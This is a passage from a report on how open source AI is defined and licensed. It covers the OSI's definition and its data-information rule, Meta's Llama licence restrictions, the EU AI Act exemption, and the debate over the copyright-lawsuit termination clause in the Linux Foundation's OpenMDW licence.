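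This approach avoids the problem of licensing other people's work, but publishing a dataset still involves copying it. The developer who trained on the web page with all rights reserved could not lawfully publish that page, even though the MOF accepts unlicensed data. Without the full dataset, the model would miss the MOF's Class I but could still reach a lower class, while it would not qualify at all under an OSAID that required data.

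The Linux Foundation does not think a model needs open data to be open source. Shortly before the OSI finished its definition, Ibrahim Haddad of the LF AI & Data Foundation proposed two terms. An "open source AI model" would include the architecture, the weights and information about the training data, under licences that allow unrestricted use and modification. An "open science AI model" would add the training data, all the source code and everything else needed to reproduce a similar model. Haddad wrote that the foundation would expect its community's model projects to meet the open source requirements.

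His "open source" category requires less than the OSAID because it leaves out training code and does not specify how detailed the information about the data must be. His "open science" category resembles Class I, but it requires licences to the training data, which Class I does not.

In the draft 0.0.9 thread, a participant posting as mdolan defended the same division in nearly the same words. He compared open source models to software under permissive licences such as MIT, which allow reuse without guaranteeing that anyone can rebuild the program. He also warned that requiring precise identification of datasets would encourage copyright lawsuits. An opponent replied that a permissive licence does not stop anyone from studying a program, and that fine-tuning a model is more like adjusting a program's settings than modifying its code.

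mdolan conceded that open science projects could not build on models that lack the materials for reproduction. He thought developers and users should decide whether that made a model less useful. His position is coherent if "open source" means permission to reuse what someone has published, but the OSI's definition also promises the freedom to study how a system works.

The Linux Foundation has continued to work on data licensing. RedMonk's *What the OSS Summit Says About OSS in 2026* (2026), an account of the foundation's May 2026 summit, describes data as one of the last obstacles to open AI. It found no consensus on data licences, or even on which organisation should judge them.

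### The OSI's discussions since 2024

The OSI has presented version 1.0 as open to revision. At the session in October 2024, board member Sayeed Choudhury called it "a stable definition, but it's not permanent". His colleague Pamela Chestek expected the principles to last but the details of how to apply them to change.

Earlier that month, the OSI had brought data experts together in Paris to discuss how developers could share more training data. Its account of the workshop, *Open Data and Open Source AI*, describes "open datasets" as critical if AI is to be truly open, a stronger position than the one in the OSI's definition. The workshop contributed to a white paper, *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025), which called for a shift from open data towards data commons, meaning shared collections with rules for how people manage and use them.

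In 2025 the OSI concentrated on increasing the supply of usable data. It welcomed new open datasets such as EleutherAI's Common Pile, and in October it held an online conference on data governance. The programme included a session on Institutional Books 1.0, a collection of 242 billion tokens from library books (Open Source Initiative, 2025). More data of this kind would make a release requirement easier to meet and weaken the claim that the requirement would leave only a tiny niche.

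The G7 text of May 2026 narrowed the exception for withheld data and gave models with full training data their own label, which brought it closer to the critics' position. Participants in the 2024 debate had proposed a similar pair of labels. One of these participants, Shuji Sado, thought it unfair for a model with complete public datasets to share a name with one whose developer had disclosed only the minimum. But the G7's labels do not change the OSAID.

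In autumn 2026 the OSI began a series of small meetings about the definition's future. Its *Open Source AI Salons* page (2026) invited participants to help shape the definition and scheduled meetings in Raleigh on 21 October and Barcelona on 27 October. The meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. On 10 November, with version 1.0 still in place, the OSI reported that it had held the first meeting.

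### Testing the data information rule

The most direct evidence would come from rebuilding a model from its data information. Researchers could give a team the code and the data description for OLMo or Pythia, withhold the dataset, and ask the team to train an equivalent model. Because the original data exists, they could then compare both the team's dataset and its model with the originals. Johnston complained in 2024 that no practitioner had even tried to show that the draft definition protected all four freedoms.

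Such a test would need an agreed definition of "substantially equivalent". A rebuilt gardening model might match the original's overall score but no longer recommend the banned pesticide. Users might prefer the rebuilt model, but it would not help anyone find the manual that led to the original's bad advice. A successful rebuild would therefore support the OSI's claims about reuse and modification more than its claims about study. If competent teams repeatedly failed, data information would not meet the OSAID's requirement.

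Researchers could also study how people use datasets that developers have already released. If those who adapt OLMo rarely open its training data, the OSI is probably right about ordinary modification, but if they often use the data to trace errors or remove unwanted material, the critics have the better case.

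## Which licence terms count as open

Meta's Llama models would fail both standards even if Meta published all of their training data, because their licence limits who may use them and for what. Meta has called the models open source since it released Llama 2 in July 2023. According to OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), accusations of open-washing over Llama 2 reached the mainstream press, and people have since moved from the term "open source" to "open weight".

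### Llama's licence

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 under a licence it wrote itself. Anyone who accepts the licence may use, copy and modify the weights free of charge, but three of its restrictions conflict with the Open Source Definition (OSD).

Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. This affects only a handful of very large companies, but the OSD forbids discrimination against any person or group, including Meta's competitors.

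Meta also attaches an acceptable-use policy. Much of what it prohibits, such as terrorism and fraud, is already illegal, but it rules out military uses that may be lawful. That ban breaks the OSD's rule against restricting fields of use and the first of the OSAID's four freedoms. The OSI objected to both the user limit and the use policy in July 2023, when they appeared in Llama 2's licence.

The Llama 4 policy adds a regional exclusion, withholding the rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people living in the European Union and companies based there. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal. A company in Berlin may therefore use a product someone else has built on Llama 4, but it has no licence to adapt the model itself. The OSI had already objected to a similar exclusion in February 2025, when it repeated that Llama's licence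 was not open source.

A model fails both standards if its weights carry any of these terms. Llama also fails the OSAID because its training data and code are missing.

Custom licences also cause practical problems. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that unfamiliar, restrictive and unclear model licences create legal risks that real open source licences do not.

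Meta defended its use of the term when the OSI published its definition in October 2024. Meta spokesperson Faith Eischen said "there is no single open source AI definition" (thevergetoday, *Open source initiative definition artificial intelligence meta llama*, 2024). She argued that older definitions did not cover the complexities of current models, and said Meta would keep working with the OSI and others "regardless of technical definitions".

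Her argument has some merit for training data, since the OSI itself had struggled to decide what source code means for a model, but it does little to justify the licence. A limit on large companies or a ban on military use has nothing to do with a model's complexity, and the OSD has ruled out such terms in software licences for decades. Meta could drop these terms without publishing anything more, as DeepSeek did when it released its R1 model under the MIT licence.

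The Linux Foundation has not defended Llama's licence as open source. Mike Dolan, who runs its legal programmes, described the Llama family as "admittedly not OSI-approved" in a message to the OSI's licence-review mailing list (Dolan, 2026, in *For Approval*). He added that many of the models people most want to use have licences that would not meet the OSI's standards.

### The label under the EU AI Act

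Calling a model open source can also affect a developer's legal duties. The EU's AI Act of 2024 exempts developers of open source general-purpose models from writing technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on their models. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model.

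Developers who use the exemption must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that the Act classes as a systemic risk, and the Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 calculations. By Meta's figures, its largest Llama 3.1 model exceeded that amount.

Calling a model "open source" is not enough to qualify for the exemption. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 disqualify licences whose restrictions depend on the number of users, which counts against Llama's 700-million-user limit. The guidelines allow proportionate safety restrictions, which the OSD does not. Unlike the OSAID, they require neither training code nor a description of the training data detailed enough to rebuild it.

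### One licence for the whole release

Even developers who want to use open licences can find them hard to apply. The MOF recommends different licences for code, data and documents. Academic researchers who wanted to follow it told the Linux Foundation that they could not work out which licence went with which part, and asked for one licence that would cover everything. In response, the foundation wrote OpenMDW and released version 1.0 in 2025 with the PyTorch Foundation, its subsidiary for the PyTorch machine-learning software.

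OpenMDW applies to "Model Materials", meaning one or more models and any related data, documentation and software that the developer provides under the licence. Users may "deal in" these materials "without restriction". The permission covers copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights, so it still has some effect if a court decides that copyright does not protect weights. Anyone who passes the materials on must include the licence and any notices of origin. Unlike Apache 2.0, OpenMDW does not require people to state their changes.

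The licence places no conditions on a model's outputs. It also gives no assurance that the developer had the right to use everything in the model, and leaves users to deal with any claims from other rights holders.

Antipov (2026) points out in *Слово «open» стало любимым маркетингом ИИ* that OpenMDW does not oblige anyone to release training data or code. Dolan says the drafters had partial releases in mind, including MOF Class II models that come without data-processing code. A developer can also publish only the weights under OpenMDW, or keep some parts of a release under other licences.

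A permissive licence is therefore poor evidence that a release is complete. Half of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla report have an OSI-approved licence, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. But in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla reports that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined in August 2026 included the data information that the OSAID requires.

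### Adoption in 2026

The Linux Foundation released OpenMDW 1.1 on 28 May 2026. NVIDIA announced at the same time that it would use the licence for future releases in four model families: Cosmos, Isaac GR00T, Ising and Nemotron. Older models in those families do not change licence automatically.

By 13 August, NVIDIA had put 19 models under OpenMDW version 1.1, according to Dolan. Arcee AI had moved six of its Trinity models to that version, and Poolside had used it for a coding model. ByteDance, IBM and BAAI had released models under version 1.0. Antipov lists Meta among the companies whose representatives helped develop the licence, but Dolan's examples of adopters do not include Meta.

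*OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), a post on the licence's own website, reports a later count of 48 groups of releases from 12 publishers. The count excludes copies and converted versions, which would have inflated the total. NVIDIA accounted for 30 of the 48 groups, so the licence's spread still depends heavily on one company.

Dolan says an earlier NVIDIA licence inspired the only substantive change between versions 1.0 and 1.1, which became the main point of dispute when the Linux Foundation submitted version 1.1 to the OSI on 13 August.

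### The clause on copyright lawsuits

Under version 1.0, users lose their rights if they sue anyone on the grounds that the model materials infringe a patent. Version 1.1 extends this to copyright lawsuits. The clause exempts users who sue in response to a similar lawsuit against them.

Suppose the publisher of one of the gardening manuals runs the group's model on its website, then discovers that the group trained the model on its manual without permission. Under version 1.1, the publisher would lose the right to use the model if it sued the group for copyright infringement and claimed that the model itself is an illegal copy. Version 1.0 would let it sue and keep using the model.

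Many open source licences have similar patent clauses. They differ in which lawsuits end a user's rights and in how much the user loses.

| Licence | Lawsuit that ends the user's rights | Rights lost | OSI-approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Patent claim about the licensed work | Patent rights | Yes |
| Mozilla Public License 2.0 | Patent claim about the licensed work | Copyright and patent rights | Yes |
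| Open Software License 3.0 | Patent claim about the licensed work, against the licensor or any user | All | Yes |
| OCLC Research Public License 2.0 | Any intellectual property claim about the program, against a contributor | Those granted by that contributor | Yes |
| OpenMDW 1.1 | Patent or copyright claim about the model materials, against anyone | All | Submitted August 2026 |
| Llama 4 licence | Intellectual property claim about the model or its outputs, against anyone | All | No |

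Fontana (2026), in *For Approval*, raised the issue within an hour of the submission. He worried about the extension to copyright and about how much a user could lose. Someone who sued over a model's weights might also lose the right to use Python code that came with them. He pointed out that many open source developers already believe AI companies have misused their work. If one of them found that a model was producing software copied from their own, suing could mean losing the right to use the model and the related code.

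Fontana also thought it was unclear what the "Model Materials" included. A developer might spread several models and their documentation across different websites, and a user would not know which of them a lawsuit would put at risk. Dolan answered that the clause covers only what the developer provided under the same agreement, so a claim about one model does not affect others released separately. He agreed that developers should make this clear, and suggested the foundation could publish guidance on listing the contents of each release.

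Writing in a private capacity in *For Approval*, Simon Phipps (2026) made the more basic objection that a licence "cannot assure software freedom" if it takes away "Freedom 0" over a copyright claim. The free software movement uses that term for the freedom to run a program for any purpose. Phipps had seen no evidence that any OSI-approved licence ended users' rights for that reason.

### The Linux Foundation's reply

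Dolan replied that the OSI had already approved licences under which a patent lawsuit also ends copyright permissions. The Mozilla Public License and the Open Software License both work this way. In his view, the principle is that nobody should benefit from a licence while arguing in court that the licensed material is illegal. Software developers in 2004 mainly feared patent claims, but model developers are more likely to face copyright claims because they train on large amounts of other people's work.

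These precedents support the penalty but not the use of copyright lawsuits to trigger it. Dolan later found a closer match in the OCLC Research Public License, which he admitted he did not know well. That licence ends a user's rights if the user brings any intellectual property lawsuit against a contributor, which answers Phipps's point about precedent. But it removes only the rights granted by the contributor being sued, whereas OpenMDW 1.1 removes all the user's rights, whoever the user sues.

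Dolan also said that a lawsuit about a particular output does not trigger the clause unless the user claims that the model itself infringes. This partly answers Fontana's example, but it doesn't help a developer who claims that the weights contain an illegal copy of their code.

Pamela Chestek, a lawyer who was on the OSI's board in 2024, argued that copyright and patent claims should be treated differently. In a message that Dolan quotes, she points out that copyright infringement requires copying, which is deliberate. A developer could knowingly copy someone's code in breach of its licence, and the victim would lose rights by suing. She called this "antithetical to open source principles".

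Dolan replied that the victim could still sue for damages or ask a court to stop the model's distribution. He doubted that anyone would keep using a model that they believed had stolen their work. That is plausible for a developer who can choose another model, but some of those most likely to have a case are companies that have already built a product on the model, and they would have to replace it or give up the claim.

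Chestek was willing to accept version 1.0 if the foundation changed a separate paragraph, which makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights. She thought a court might treat this as a duty, and so as a condition of the licence. Dolan said it was only a disclaimer and offered to explain this in the licence's FAQ.

### How the OSI will judge it

The OSD does not mention which lawsuits may end a licence. Dolan concluded that OpenMDW meets the published requirements and that his critics were proposing new ones. Fontana replied that earlier approvals do not bind the OSI. Under the OSI's review process, a licence must also "provide software freedom", and reviewers may reject one on that ground without identifying a breach of the OSD.

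Participants disagreed on how to apply this test. McCoy Smith, an OSI board member, asked why a licence may end someone's copyright permissions over a patent lawsuit but not over a copyright lawsuit. In messages quoted by Dolan, Smith asked for a test specific enough to use on other licences, and the lawyer Luis Villa complained that the OSI had never defined "software freedom". Another participant, Joshua Gay, suggested that the OSI could clarify the term by explaining each decision.

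Smith said the OSI judges AI licences against both the OSD and the OSAID. Fontana warned against holding OpenMDW to a looser standard, because people could use the licence for software unrelated to AI.

If the OSI does not approve OpenMDW, a developer could publish every required part of a model under that licence alone and still not meet the OSAID.

The OSI has little experience with open source AI licences. In December 2025 its board described the ModelGo licences as the first "serious" ones it had received, according to the Open Source Initiative's *2025-12-19 Board Meeting* (2025). Reviewers were still discussing a resubmitted version in August 2026.

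The latest evidence on OpenMDW is from 16 September 2026, when Antipov described version 1.1 as submitted for possible approval and reported no decision. The Open Source Initiative's *2026-06-29 Board Meeting* (2026) records that the board had arranged to meet in Halifax on 24 September.
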